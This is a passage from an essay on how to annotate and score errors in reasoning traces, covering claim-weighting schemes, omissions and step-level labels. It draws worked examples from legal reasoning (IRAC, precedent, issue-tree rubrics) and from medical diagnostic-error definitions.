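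Harald Wohlrapp objected that nobody can count such exceptions, because a general principle can have any number of them depending on how one describes the situations. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* answers that people judge rough quantities without counting, as they do when they choose the shortest supermarket queue. That seems right, but it only supports rough categories such as strong, moderate and weak. If the categories are given numbers, the choice of numbers can decide the verdict. Suppose four strong reasons favour a conclusion, and five moderate and five weak ones oppose it. If the categories score 3, 2 and 1, the conclusion loses 12 to 15. If they score 10, 5 and 2, it wins 40 to 35. (The paper reverses these two results, but its point still holds.) Rubrics that put weights on moral criteria have the same problem.

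Hitchcock, in *Appeals to considerations*, points out that weighing reasons is only one way to judge whether a conclusion follows from the considerations offered for it, and that some conclusions follow conclusively. If a statute bars a claim, for instance, no number of sympathetic facts will outweigh the statute. An annotator can safely mark a weighing step wrong if it treats a decisive reason as one among many, relies on a false reason without which the conclusion would change, or ignores a reason accepted earlier in the trace. If the annotator's only objection is that the step gives a reason too much weight, another competent annotator may well disagree.

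### One step under three scoring schemes

Suppose two traces about the tenant each begin with a long step that sets out the facts. According to the file, the tenant signed on 1 July and pays £900 a month, the lease ends on 30 June and requires sixty days' notice, and the landlord received the tenant's letter on 29 April. Trace A gets everything right except the notice period, which it gives as thirty days. Trace B gives the wrong signing date and the wrong rent. Both correctly conclude that the notice was in time.

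The conclusion depends on only three of the five facts: the end date, the notice period and the arrival of the letter. The weighted scheme below counts each of these six times as much as the signing date or the rent.

| Scheme | Trace A | Trace B | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: any false claim makes the step wrong | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Fraction of true claims | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 | A |
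| Weighted by what the conclusion needs | 14/20 = 0.7 | 18/20 = 0.9 | B |

The weighted scheme gives the most sensible order, with B above A, since B has every fact that matters and A reaches its conclusion from the wrong deadline. But this order depends on the chosen weights. If a needed claim counts exactly twice as much as the others, both steps score 0.75, and with any smaller weight A scores higher.

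The fraction of true claims has two further weaknesses. A writer can raise it by adding true but useless facts, and five of these would lift A from 0.8 to 0.9. The fraction also depends on how the text is split into claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. The sentence is half true if split into four claims, but entirely false if split into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic". The researchers also applied several splitting methods to the same model-written biographies. Depending on the method, the average number of claims that the original text supported ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, and the factuality scores changed as well.

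In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how much an unweighted score changes when an answer's most important piece of information is removed or falsified. They had a model answer 6,733 questions and then make both changes to each answer. For open-ended questions, the average share of true claims was 83.62 per cent before the change, 78.84 per cent after falsification and 83.58 per cent after removal. They also tried a stricter test, which flags an answer if any vital claim in it is false. For questions with a single right answer, this test flagged 90 per cent of the falsified answers but also 45 per cent of the unaltered ones. Some of the unaltered answers probably contained errors, since a model wrote them, but a test that flags nearly half of them is hard to use.

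Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. Writing them down is part of the answer. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details without a rubric, Cohen's kappa was 0.18. With a written rubric, it was 0.66, although the pair of models and the set of details had also changed.

### Sound steps, insufficient trace

A score that counts only written claims cannot detect missing ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of expected facts that an answer contains, weighted by importance. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for a reasoning trace to fail even though each step is good.

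They call a step sound if the evidence supplied with the question and the preceding steps support it. One unwarranted claim makes the whole step unsound. The local soundness of a trace is the product

L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ,

where each ℓ is 1 for a sound step and 0 for an unsound one. Only substantive steps count, so headings, plans and restatements of the question drop out. A single unsound step makes L zero. But a writer can also repair L by saying less: if nothing else depends on the unsound step, deleting it raises L to 1. A trace with no substantive steps at all has an L of 1 as well, because an empty product equals 1.

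Two further conditions apply to the trace as a whole. Alignment (A) is 1 if the trace addresses the question, with the right entity, relation and type of answer. Closure (C) is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. A response is globally sufficient if A × C = 1. The local-global gap is the case where L is 1 but A × C is 0.

In one example, the question is which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model's trace states that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. All of this is true and relevant, but the model then answers *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*. More evidence would not have helped, because the trace had already established the right answer.

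To find out how common such cases are, Chu and colleagues took 866 questions from three benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. They had three models answer each question, for a total of 2,598 responses. Two annotators independently labelled every response. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and the closure before seeing the reference answer, so that a right or wrong result could not influence those judgments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the soundness of steps, 0.74 for alignment and 0.80 for closure, so it was evidently no harder to agree on the whole trace than on its steps.

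Of the 2,598 responses, 313 were globally insufficient, and 145 of these (46.3 per cent) were sound at every step. In 69 of the 145, as in the film example, the trace established the right answer but the model submitted a different one. In 51 the trace addressed the wrong target. In the other 25 it stopped short of the answer, and only these are omissions in the ordinary sense. Another 371 responses were globally sufficient but contained an unsound step.

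Chu and colleagues then tested three automatic verifiers that check claims against the evidence. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of the reliable traces, the best verifier caught 11.0 per cent of the gap cases and 40.8 per cent of the traces with an unsound step. This is expected, since the steps in the gap cases contain no unsupported claim. A judge given only the question and the trace caught two thirds of the traces with the wrong target. Another judge, which checked whether the trace established the answer, caught 56.5 per cent of the cases where the model had submitted an answer different from the one in its trace. Both judges still missed more than half of the gap cases overall.

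Ordinary fine-tuning on well-supported responses made the models more accurate and their steps sounder, but it also raised the share of responses with the gap from 5.4 per cent to more than 10 per cent. A training method that targeted evidence, alignment and closure separately kept that share to 6.2 per cent.

These figures come from factual questions for which the models had all the evidence they needed. Chu and colleagues screened out a third of their original 1,300 questions, most often because a link in the evidence was missing or the question was ambiguous. Many legal disputes and diagnoses would fail the same screening, so the 46.3 per cent is weak evidence of how often good steps lead to a bad legal opinion or diagnosis.

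### When something counts as missing

Annotators need a rule for which omissions matter, even when the missing step is trivial. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset treats as necessary and another as unnecessary.

Chu and colleagues' study uses a strict rule for closure. Suppose a trace gives the date of the tenant's letter and then, with no further steps, concludes that the notice was in time. Under this rule, a receipt in the file could not fill the gap, because the receipt does not appear in the trace. The charitable rule from informal logic would let the writer rely on the receipt. Neither rule is wrong, but annotators who follow different rules will find different omissions.

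AI judges tend to be charitable about missing steps, whether or not the task calls for it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required computation from solutions to mathematics problems and asked four models whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78 and 99 per cent of these solutions. Madiraju notes that this is defensible where a reader can infer the deleted step. Accepting a gap is harder to defend in *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of formal derivations, where model judges accepted a proof that omitted the rule linking its premises to its conclusion.

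People miss omissions too. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI explanation of a moral judgment and asked whether its reasoning contained an error. When the explanation lacked a critical premise or inference, 39.4 per cent said yes, compared with 69.0 per cent when it contained a contradiction and 66.3 per cent when it contained an invented detail. When it had no planted error, 15.5 per cent said yes. Some readers may have overlooked a missing premise out of charity rather than carelessness, because they thought it too obvious to state.

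Telling an AI judge to look for omissions only partly helps. When Park and colleagues gave a judge a prompt that targeted omissions, it found 90 per cent of them but also reported errors in half of the clean explanations. With a prompt that described all three types of error, it found 79 per cent and reported errors in 20 per cent of the clean explanations. Fox and colleagues got better results on clinical notes by having the model first list the facts that the consultation established and then check the note for each one, but their most sensitive version still caught only 37 per cent of the notes with an omission. Human annotators could work in the same order, writing down what the conclusion needs before they read the trace. An item on that list would count as missing if the conclusion fails without it and the guide does not allow a reader to supply it.

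### Where to record an omission

A false claim has a place in the text, but an omission does not. Suppose that notice counts only when it reaches the landlord, that nothing in the file shows when the letter arrived, and that someone writes:

> 1. The lease ends on 30 June and requires sixty days' notice.
> 2. So notice was due by 1 May.
> 3. The tenant wrote to the landlord on 28 April.
> 4. So the tenant gave notice in time.
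> 5. So the lease ended on 30 June.
> 6. So the tenant owes no rent for July.

The trace never mentions the letter's arrival. Where the annotator records this determines the "first error" label:

| Place of the record | First error | Effect on the other labels |
|---|---|---|
| The step before the gap | 3 | A true statement carries the mark of an error |
| The step that needed the missing fact | 4 | Steps 1 to 3 stay correct, and steps 5 and 6 inherit the error |
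| The conclusion | 6 | Steps 4 and 5 count as correct although they rely on the gap |
| The whole trace | None | All six steps count as correct |

*STEPS* (2026), which uses a model to locate errors in mathematical solutions, follows the first of these rules. This helps someone who wants to rewrite the solution from the marked step, but a reward model trained on the labels would learn to treat a true sentence as a mistake. Recording the omission at the conclusion marks where the error becomes visible, which *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns may not be the step where it was introduced. A missing fact, such as the letter's arrival, is best recorded at the step that needed it. Similarly, if a trace says "Next, we add 42 to 16" and never explains the 42, Lee and Hockenmaier assign the error to that step.

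Other omissions can't be tied to such a step. If the parent in Wellman's example never mentions the lawn, the claim that the film is ideal for children is unaffected. Only the final weighing is worse, so the omission should be recorded at the conclusion. If a trace overlooks a whole legal issue, there may be no sentence that relied on it, in which case the omission can only be recorded by labelling the whole trace.

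Translation researchers have long had to mark omissions. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators mark a special word that stands for anything missing. Under the guidelines described in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), they can mark the untranslated words in the source text. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), they insert the missing content into the translation and mark the insertion. Insertion would suit reasoning traces well. The annotator would add a step between 3 and 4, "the letter reached the landlord by 1 May", and label it missing. This gives the error a position without marking a true statement as wrong, and it makes annotators state what they think is missing. They might insert different steps, but the disagreement would be visible.

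An annotator who reads in order also cannot know at step 4 whether the writer will turn to the letter's arrival at step 5, and an annotator who stops at the first error, as in Lightman and colleagues' practice, never finds out. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) describes a system that compares videos of people cooking with the recipe. It reports omitted steps only when the video ends, because the cook may still perform them. It also counts a botched attempt at a step as an attempt, so that the same mistake is not reported as both an error and an omission. A trace that gives the wrong date for the letter's arrival should likewise be labeled only as making a false claim.

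If a dataset stores only the position of the first error, it loses any omission recorded on the whole trace, and the trace looks faultless. The film trace would also look faultless unless the dataset counts the answer line as a step. Chu and colleagues avoid this by labelling soundness, alignment and closure separately, so a trace with no first error can still fail.

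## Legal reasoning: mistakes of rule, fact and issue

Law students learn to write their answers in a fixed order, called IRAC, partly so that they do not overlook an issue. They name the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw the conclusion. In the earlier example, the issue is whether the tenant gave notice in time, and the rule is that the lease requires sixty days' notice. Applying the rule means comparing the date the letter arrived with the deadline, and the conclusion is whether the tenant met it.

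Each part can contain its own kind of mistake. A writer who never considers whether the landlord agreed to shorter notice may have missed an issue. A writer who says the notice period is thirty days has the rule wrong, while one who counts sixty days back from 30 June and arrives at 15 May has misapplied the right rule. A writer who concludes that the tenant must pay a year's rent for late notice has added a consequence without a rule to support it.

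In real judgments the parts are harder to tell apart. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), pairs of annotators independently marked the parts of ten cases. Their agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha for freely marked passages, was 0.88 for background facts, 0.72 for conclusions, 0.61 for rules and 0.57 for analysis. Judges often state a rule and apply it in the same sentence, which may explain the lower figures. Templates seem to help. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), trained graduate students used templates based on IRAC to record about 43 steps per court decision, and reached an alpha of 0.83.

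### Rules that come from earlier cases

Many legal rules come from earlier decisions, or precedents. A lawyer who relies on a precedent argues that the present case resembles the earlier one in the respects that determined its outcome. The simplest mistake is to cite a case that is on the right topic but does not support the lawyer's point. The annotators in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) therefore had to check whether the cited authority supported the legal proposition in the text, not just whether it covered the same subject.

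A writer can also cite the right case and read it too broadly. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a bank that managed a pooled trust fund wanted a court to approve its accounts, which would stop the beneficiaries from suing it for mismanagement. The US Supreme Court required the bank to write to the beneficiaries whose addresses it already had. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an answer in which GPT-4o extended this duty to everyone the bank could identify through reasonable investigation.

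An analogy to *Mullane* could also fail by overlooking whether anyone represents the absent people. The Court accepted incomplete notice partly because a guardian represented all the beneficiaries in the proceedings. A writer who applies the case where there is no such representative has to explain why that difference does not matter. Lawyers may well disagree about whether it matters, so an annotator can safely mark a missing explanation as an error, but not always the analogy itself.

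### Law, fact and discretion

Lawyers also divide mistakes into errors of law and errors of fact, and the division matters most on appeal. US appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, but they leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless these are clearly wrong, largely because the trial judge heard the witnesses. Where the law gives the judge discretion, such as over the length of a sentence within a legal range, appeal courts intervene only if the judge abused it. Even when they find a mistake, they may let the result stand if the mistake did not affect it.

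An appeal court can therefore uphold a finding that its own judges would not have made, and two trial judges can give different sentences on the same facts without either making an error. An annotation form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" applies one threshold for error to all these steps, although the legal system uses several.

Many steps mix law and fact. How fast someone drove is a question of fact, but whether that speed was careless also depends on a legal standard. Annotators may even disagree about whether a passage contains legal reasoning. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether passages from court decisions relied on legal provisions without citing them. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. A third annotator reviewed the 339 disagreements and found that 43.4 per cent involved passages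 that merely described facts or a party's claims.

### A rule that a later court rejects

In 2007, police in Alabama arrested Willie Davis, a passenger in a car, and then searched the car and found a gun. The federal appeals court for the region had held such searches lawful. Two years later, the US Supreme Court rejected that reading of the Constitution in another case, which made the search of Davis's car unlawful too. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the gun as evidence, because the police had reasonably relied on binding precedent.

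The officers were wrong about the law under the later reading, but they had not been careless. Under the working definition from informal logic, whether a step is correct depends on the information available at the time, so "this search is lawful" was a correct step in 2007 but would be a mistake in a trace written in 2012. A labelling guide for law therefore has to specify the date of the law that annotators should apply.

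A reversal can still show that a judge was careless. If the higher court finds that the judge ignored a clause of the statute, the judge's step was wrong from the start, because the judge could have read the clause. Similarly, a lawyer who calls a reading settled when courts are divided overstates its certainty, even if the courts later adopt that reading.

### One label for most mistakes

Mishra and colleagues adapted 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, the rules on which court may hear a lawsuit and how the case proceeds. Each question came with an explanation of the relevant law, so the models did not have to recall it. Annotators examined 120 reasoning chains, which four models had written for the same 30 questions. They labelled about 537 steps, called premises, and then the conclusion of each chain:

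| Part of the chain | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Misinterpretation (error of law) | The step misreads, omits or misapplies part of the law, the situation or the question |
| Premise | Irrelevant premise (error of law) | The step is unnecessary or distracting, even if it is true |
| Premise | Factual hallucination (error of fact) | The step contradicts the given facts or invents new ones |
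| Conclusion | Wrong, from false or from incomplete premises | The chain selects the wrong option |
| Conclusion | Right, from false or from incomplete premises | The chain selects the right option without adequate support |
| Conclusion | Right, with hallucinated content | The chain selects the right option but misstates its content |

The annotators found no error in 405 premises. They recorded 115 misinterpretations, eight factual hallucinations and eight irrelevant premises. Misinterpretation, which accounts for nearly nine in ten of the recorded errors, covers missed issues, misunderstood rules and misapplied rules, so readers have to check the annotators' explanations to learn which part of IRAC went wrong. Classing an irrelevant premise as an error of law is also odd, because a judge who makes a true but needless remark has not misstated any law.

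Two scores summarise the labels. Soundness is the share of a chain's premises that are free of error. Correctness is 1 if every premise and the conclusion are correct, and 0 otherwise. If a chain reaches the right final option but one of its five premises is false, its soundness is 0.8 and its correctness is 0. When GPT-4o annotated its own chains on all 175 questions, their average soundness was 0.78 and their average correctness was 0.45, while 74 per cent of the final answers were right. Newer models have superseded all five that Mishra and colleagues tested, so these rates don't show how current systems perform.

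Three of the student annotators independently labelled ten chains and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.82. But they had the textbook's answers, and Mishra and colleagues note that recognising a misinterpretation requires the expert answer. Disagreement arose mainly between the students and GPT-4o, which labelled many of the premises the students called misinterpretations as irrelevant premises or factual hallucinations, and vice versa. Mishra and colleagues then had GPT-4o explain each error and compared the explanations as well as the labels. By that measure, GPT-4o matched the students on 84 to 91 per cent of the faulty premises, depending on which model had written them.

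Other researchers use finer categories. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, describe a system that checks and corrects its own reasoning about Hong Kong cases. It sorts mistakes into eight types:

- misapplied legal principles
- reasoning that conflicts with the facts
- errors in the scope of compensation
- judgments that nobody can enforce
- flawed assessment of the chain of evidence
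- wrongly assigned joint liability
- neglected key disputes
- biased sentencing

These types are useful for choosing a remedy, such as looking up a statute or tracing a claim back to the evidence. But not all of them describe faulty inferences, since a judge can reason well and still issue an unenforceable order. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students applied nine error types to 480 model outputs about Vietnamese law and reached a kappa of 0.72 before discussing their differences.

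### Where does Marla live?

One question that Mishra and colleagues used shows why these labels are hard to keep apart. A person's state citizenship in US federal court depends on domicile, the last state where the person lived with the intent to remain indefinitely. "Indefinitely" here means without a plan to leave at a definite time or on a definite event.

Marla grew up in Montana and moved to Denver, Colorado, for a two-year hairdressing course, with a six-month lease on a flat. If she liked the course, she would finish it and look for work in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly in Montana. If she didn't, she would leave it and look for work, hopefully in Denver. According to the textbook, she is domiciled in Colorado because her stay is open-ended.

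One model reasoned that the six-month lease showed she did not intend to stay indefinitely, and answered Montana. The annotator labelled the step a misinterpretation because the lease alone could not establish this. That seems right, since the lease has some bearing on her plans but far too little to outweigh the other facts.

Another model wrote that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous" and answered Colorado. GPT-4o, as the annotator, labeled this a misinterpretation too, giving as its reason that her plans were open-ended, not ambiguous. That label is hard to defend, because Marla had not made up her mind and Mishra and colleagues themselves call her plans ambiguous when they introduce the example. The step would be a mistake if the model had treated her indecision as proof that she did not intend to stay, but it then wrote that she had no definite plans to leave.

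In a third chain, the model wrote that Marla's intent to stay for the duration of her course could make Colorado her domicile. GPT-4o labelled the step a misinterpretation under one prompt and a factual hallucination under another, and a final prompt that combined the results kept only the misinterpretation. Both labels have some basis. The step gets the law wrong because the legal test excludes a stay meant to end with a definite event. It also misstates the facts, since Marla had not decided to finish the course.

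### Turning judgments into trees of issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) compares a trace with what a court decided on each issue, instead of asking annotators what kind of mistake a step contains. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 judgments from Korean district courts. A language model turned each judgment into a tree with the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order at the top. Each issue below them contains a party's argument and the court's conclusion about it.

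In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer after a death. They must show that the death was an insured accident, which means showing that it was sudden, fortuitous and external. The claim therefore has four issues below it: the accident itself and its three requirements. A trace gets 5 points for the right final order, up to 2 points for covering the issues, and up to 3 points for deciding them as the court did. With four issues, it gets 0.5 points for each one it covers and another 0.75 if it also decides that issue correctly.

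Suppose the court found the death sudden and fortuitous but not external, and dismissed the claim. Three traces would score as follows:

| Trace | Order | Coverage | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts dismissal without discussing any issue | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicts dismissal because the death was not external and so not an insured accident | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Discusses all four issues, wrongly finds the death external, and orders payment | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

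The third trace contains one original mistake, but the score counts it three times, for the external cause, the insured accident and the order. A correct guess at the order, with no reasoning, scores higher. No trace with the wrong order can score more than 5 points, however well it covers the issues.

The trees do help show what went wrong. Lee and colleagues distinguish a decomposition error, where a model misses the issues that a larger one depends on, from a deduction error, where it finds an issue but decides it wrongly. In the insurance case, EXAONE-3.5 never listed the three conditions for an accident. OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's misleading report and wrongly concluded that the cause of death was choking.

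### What the lawyers agreed on

To test the rubric, Lee and colleagues had two groups of Korean lawyers mark the same answers to 44 problems, with 300 issues in total. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, but it measures agreement on the ten-point total, not on single issues. Half the points depend on the final order, which is usually easy to compare with the court's. Disagreements can also cancel out. If one lawyer marks "sudden" as covered and correct and "fortuitous" as missing, and another does the reverse, their totals are the same. Lee and colleagues report how often the groups chose each combination of labels for single issues, but they give no alpha for them.

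The lawyers' task was also narrower than judging the quality of the reasoning. They checked whether an answer mentioned an issue, giving credit for any legally equivalent argument, and whether it reached the court's conclusion. For sums of money, the exact amount and the date from which interest ran had to match. Seven lawyers took less than thirteen hours in all, or a little over a minute per issue for each group. In that time they could compare an answer with a key, but could hardly work out whether the court was right.

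Lee and colleagues' choice of cases also made agreement easier. They tried to keep only civil and administrative judgments whose final order, in their view, followed from the law without judicial discretion, by removing those containing terms such as "compensation for damages", "negligence rate" and "compensation for pain and suffering". This is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but it also removes many of the disputes in which competent judges would be most likely to differ. We can therefore infer little from the 0.87 about how well lawyers would agree on a fair sum for an injury. Even the cases they kept surely leave some room for judgment, for instance over whether the evidence shows an external cause of death.

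Using the court's opinion as the answer key has drawbacks. A model gets no credit for a good argument that the court did not discuss, and a higher court may later reverse the judgment. Citations are even harder to score. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers associated with the same legal rule, although each judgment cited only one or two of them. They left citations out of the score because marking every other citation wrong would have penalised correct ones.

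### Is a dissenting judge's step an error?

In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the US Supreme Court held that states did not have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant facing a serious criminal charge. Justice Hugo Black dissented, and in 1963 he wrote the Court's opinion in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, which overruled *Betts*. An annotator who used the Court's latest ruling as the answer key would have marked Black's conclusion wrong in 1942 and right after *Gideon*.

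A judge's step is therefore not an error just because the judge lost the vote. Annotators can mark ordinary mistakes in a dissent, such as a misquoted statute or a fact that the record contradicts, regardless of who won. They should also consider what the writer was trying to do. Black was arguing for a better reading of the Constitution, which he was free to do as a member of the Court. A trial judge who applied his dissent as existing law in 1950 would have made an error of law, even with the same arguments.

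Some automatic labelling methods penalise dissent more heavily. Shi and colleagues score each step for correctness, for progress towards the judgment, and for "potential", the share of sampled continuations that end in the court's actual decision. The lowest of the three becomes the step's score, and anything below 0.5 counts as an error. A well-argued step towards the dissent's conclusion could easily score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and it would then count as an error even though it fits the facts and the law.

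Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, score the reasoning and the outcome separately. They had GPT-5.4, a much later model than those in the civil procedure study, assess free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students checked the model's assessments for four steps: whether the state had interfered with free speech, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate. The students then rated how comprehensive each step was from 1 to 5, using the court's own assessment as the reference.

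When the prompt set out these steps in detail, the average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45, but the share of correct predictions fell from 82 to 77 per cent. That drop is one case out of 22, and always predicting a violation would also have scored 77 per cent, so little can be inferred from the accuracy figures about the quality of the reasoning. Under this scheme, a dissenter who worked through all four steps and disagreed with the court only about proportionality could still get credit for the analysis, although the students might rate the last step lower because it differed from the court's.

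### The first false step or the fatal one

Raters who stop at the first false step may stop at a trivial one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO*, use another rule. Their system answers exam questions on Chinese civil law, and they classified its 430 wrong answers by the earliest step that made the final answer unrecoverable. Suppose the tenant's letter arrived on 20 May and someone writes:

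> 1. The tenant signed the lease on 3 July.
> 2. The lease ends on 30 June and requires thirty days' notice.
> 3. So notice was due by 31 May.
> 4. The letter arrived on 20 May, so the notice was in time.

Step 1 is the first false step, because the tenant actually signed on 1 July, but the signing date doesn't affect the answer. Chen and colleagues' rule puts the error at step 2, because the lease requires sixty days' notice and the letter came too late. That label is more useful to someone who wants to fix the answer, but a reward model trained on it would get no signal that the date in step 1 is false.

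"Unrecoverable" is also inexact, since a writer could still reread the lease at step 3 and correct the notice period. The rule must mean that the answer will be wrong unless a later step corrects the mistake. This makes it similar to the rollout labels from mathematics, which also depend on whether a step can still lead to the right answer.

Chen and colleagues attribute 158 of the 430 wrong answers, or 37 per cent, to choosing the wrong legal provision. Another 89 came from failing to check a prerequisite, such as whether a contract was valid before discussing its breach. Only 15 came from matching the facts to the wrong legal elements. The order of writing may have influenced these figures. The system has to state the provisions first, then the facts, then the conclusion, so a trace with fatal mistakes in both the provisions and the facts is classified under the provisions.

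The rule also depends heavily on the answer key, because it applies only to answers the key marks wrong. In one exam question, a company dismisses a salesman, who keeps blank contracts bearing its seal and uses one to sign a deal. According to the key, the contract is binding because the buyer had reason to think the salesman still had authority. But in the version Chen and colleagues use, the company had sent the buyer notice of the dismissal, which they acknowledge may weaken the buyer's case. A trace that relies on the notice to conclude that the contract is not binding would still count as wrong, and the annotator would have to find a fatal step in it.

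## Medical reasoning: evidence, safety checks and what could be known at the time

In medicine, the final diagnosis is often used as the answer key, but it is usually known only after the doctor has had to act. Wrong first ideas are a normal part of diagnosis, and an annotator who works backwards from the final diagnosis can find a fatal step in almost any case that began with one. A doctor lists diseases that could explain the complaint (the differential diagnosis), chooses questions and tests that would tell them apart, revises the list, and stops when one explanation has enough support. For example, if a patient is short of breath, suspecting a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) can be a good reason to order a scan, even if the scan shows no clot and the doctor drops the idea.

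*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses this view of diagnosis to check model-written traces about lung disease. Each hypothesis creates obligations. A model that proposes a pulmonary embolism, for instance, has to look for imaging evidence of a clot and consider other causes of breathlessness. Cao and Chen compiled these obligations from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and their system marks each one as satisfied, unresolved or violated. Evidence that nobody has looked for yet counts as unresolved, not as negative. The test cases reveal their evidence in three stages, and at the first stage the model has only the initial presentation. It can leave an obligation unresolved at that point without error, but settling on a diagnosis while the obligation is still open is a mistake called premature closure.

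### What counts as a diagnostic error

Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, draw on a discussion among 21 experts and report that researchers have no agreed definition of diagnostic error. In one of their examples, a doctor diagnoses influenza in a patient with a cough, flu-like symptoms and a temperature of 37.9°C. Two days later the patient's temperature is 38.9°C, and a second doctor takes an X-ray and finds pneumonia.

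Suppose the patient already had pneumonia on the first day, but no examination could have detected it. Zwaan and Singh list three definitions of diagnostic error, and *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* gives a fourth, from the US National Academy of Medicine. They give different verdicts on the first doctor:

| Definition | What makes it an error | Did the first doctor err? |
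|---|---|---|
| Graber and colleagues | The diagnosis was unintentionally delayed, wrong or missed, judging by later and more definitive information | Yes |
| National Academy of Medicine | Nobody established an accurate and timely explanation, or nobody communicated it to the patient | Probably |
| Singh | Someone missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence | No |
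| Schiff and colleagues | A mistake or failure in the diagnostic process led to a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis | No |

If the first doctor had listened to the chest and overlooked crackling sounds, all four definitions would count that as an error. Singh's definition is harder to apply to a doctor who never listened to the chest, because "available evidence" may or may not include what an examination would have revealed. Schiff and colleagues explicitly include failures to elicit signs and symptoms. The working definition from informal logic also covers this case, because it treats whatever a competent doctor would have looked for as available.

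The experts also discussed a case in which a doctor deliberately delayed a scan. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a bowel obstruction, discussed the options with her, and suggested trying a constipation medicine first and coming back if it failed. This would spare her the radiation, contrast dye and cost of a CT scan. The medicine did not work, and a scan the next day showed an obstruction caused by a hernia, which needed surgery. Most of the experts would call this a delayed diagnosis if her symptoms had made such a hernia likely. If constipation had been much more likely, waiting might have been good practice. Whether trying the medicine first was a wrong step therefore depends on how likely the hernia was at the time and how dangerous a day's delay would be, and reviewers have to estimate both afterwards.

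Ordering every test can also lead to wrong diagnoses. Zwaan and Singh point out that more aggressive testing for coeliac disease in people with chronic diarrhoea would catch missed cases but would also give some people with irritable bowel syndrome a false diagnosis. If annotators marked omitted tests as errors but not unnecessary ones, a model trained on their labels would learn to order too many tests.

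### Asking about missed opportunities

The Safer Dx instrument is a questionnaire for doctors who review patient records, built on Singh's definition. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the first version, in which the reviewer rates 12 statements from 1 (strong agreement) to 6. Some concern what the treating doctor could have noticed, for example that the patient's history suggested a diagnosis the doctor did not consider, that the findings should have prompted more tests, or that nobody acted on alarm symptoms. The last statement is that the episode contained a diagnostic error, and a rating of 1 to 3 on it counts as an error.

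One physician used the questionnaire on 389 records that other doctors had already reviewed. The physician found 71 per cent of the errors that the earlier reviewers had found, and agreed with them on 90 per cent of the records in which they had found none. This is a modest test, because the earlier reviewers had only fair agreement among themselves.

The questions are about the information available at the visit, but the reviewer can still learn the outcome. Four of the twelve statements mention the final diagnosis, and the reviewer could read the patient's record for up to a year after the visit. One of the four is about whether the doctor's original list of possibilities included the final diagnosis. It correlated strongly with the overall verdict (0.80), but a doctor would do badly on it for reasonably leaving out a very remote possibility that turned out to be the diagnosis.

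*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) used a revised version with 13 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, where 7 now means strong agreement. A rating of 5 or more on the final statement, about whether someone missed a diagnostic opportunity, counted as an error, 3 or 4 as unsure, and 2 or less as no error. Two experienced internists independently reviewed the records of 347 patients from five Swiss hospitals. They read each record in chronological order to limit hindsight bias, and took unsure cases and disagreements to senior colleagues.

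The final count was 52 patients with at least one error, or 15 per cent. The two reviewers had agreed on 86.2 per cent of the patients, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.43, because nearly all of these were patients they agreed had no error. They independently agreed on an error in 18 cases. Of the 48 cases on which they differed, 32 were counted as errors after discussion, so most of the errors in the final count were ones that one of the reviewers had not initially considered an error.

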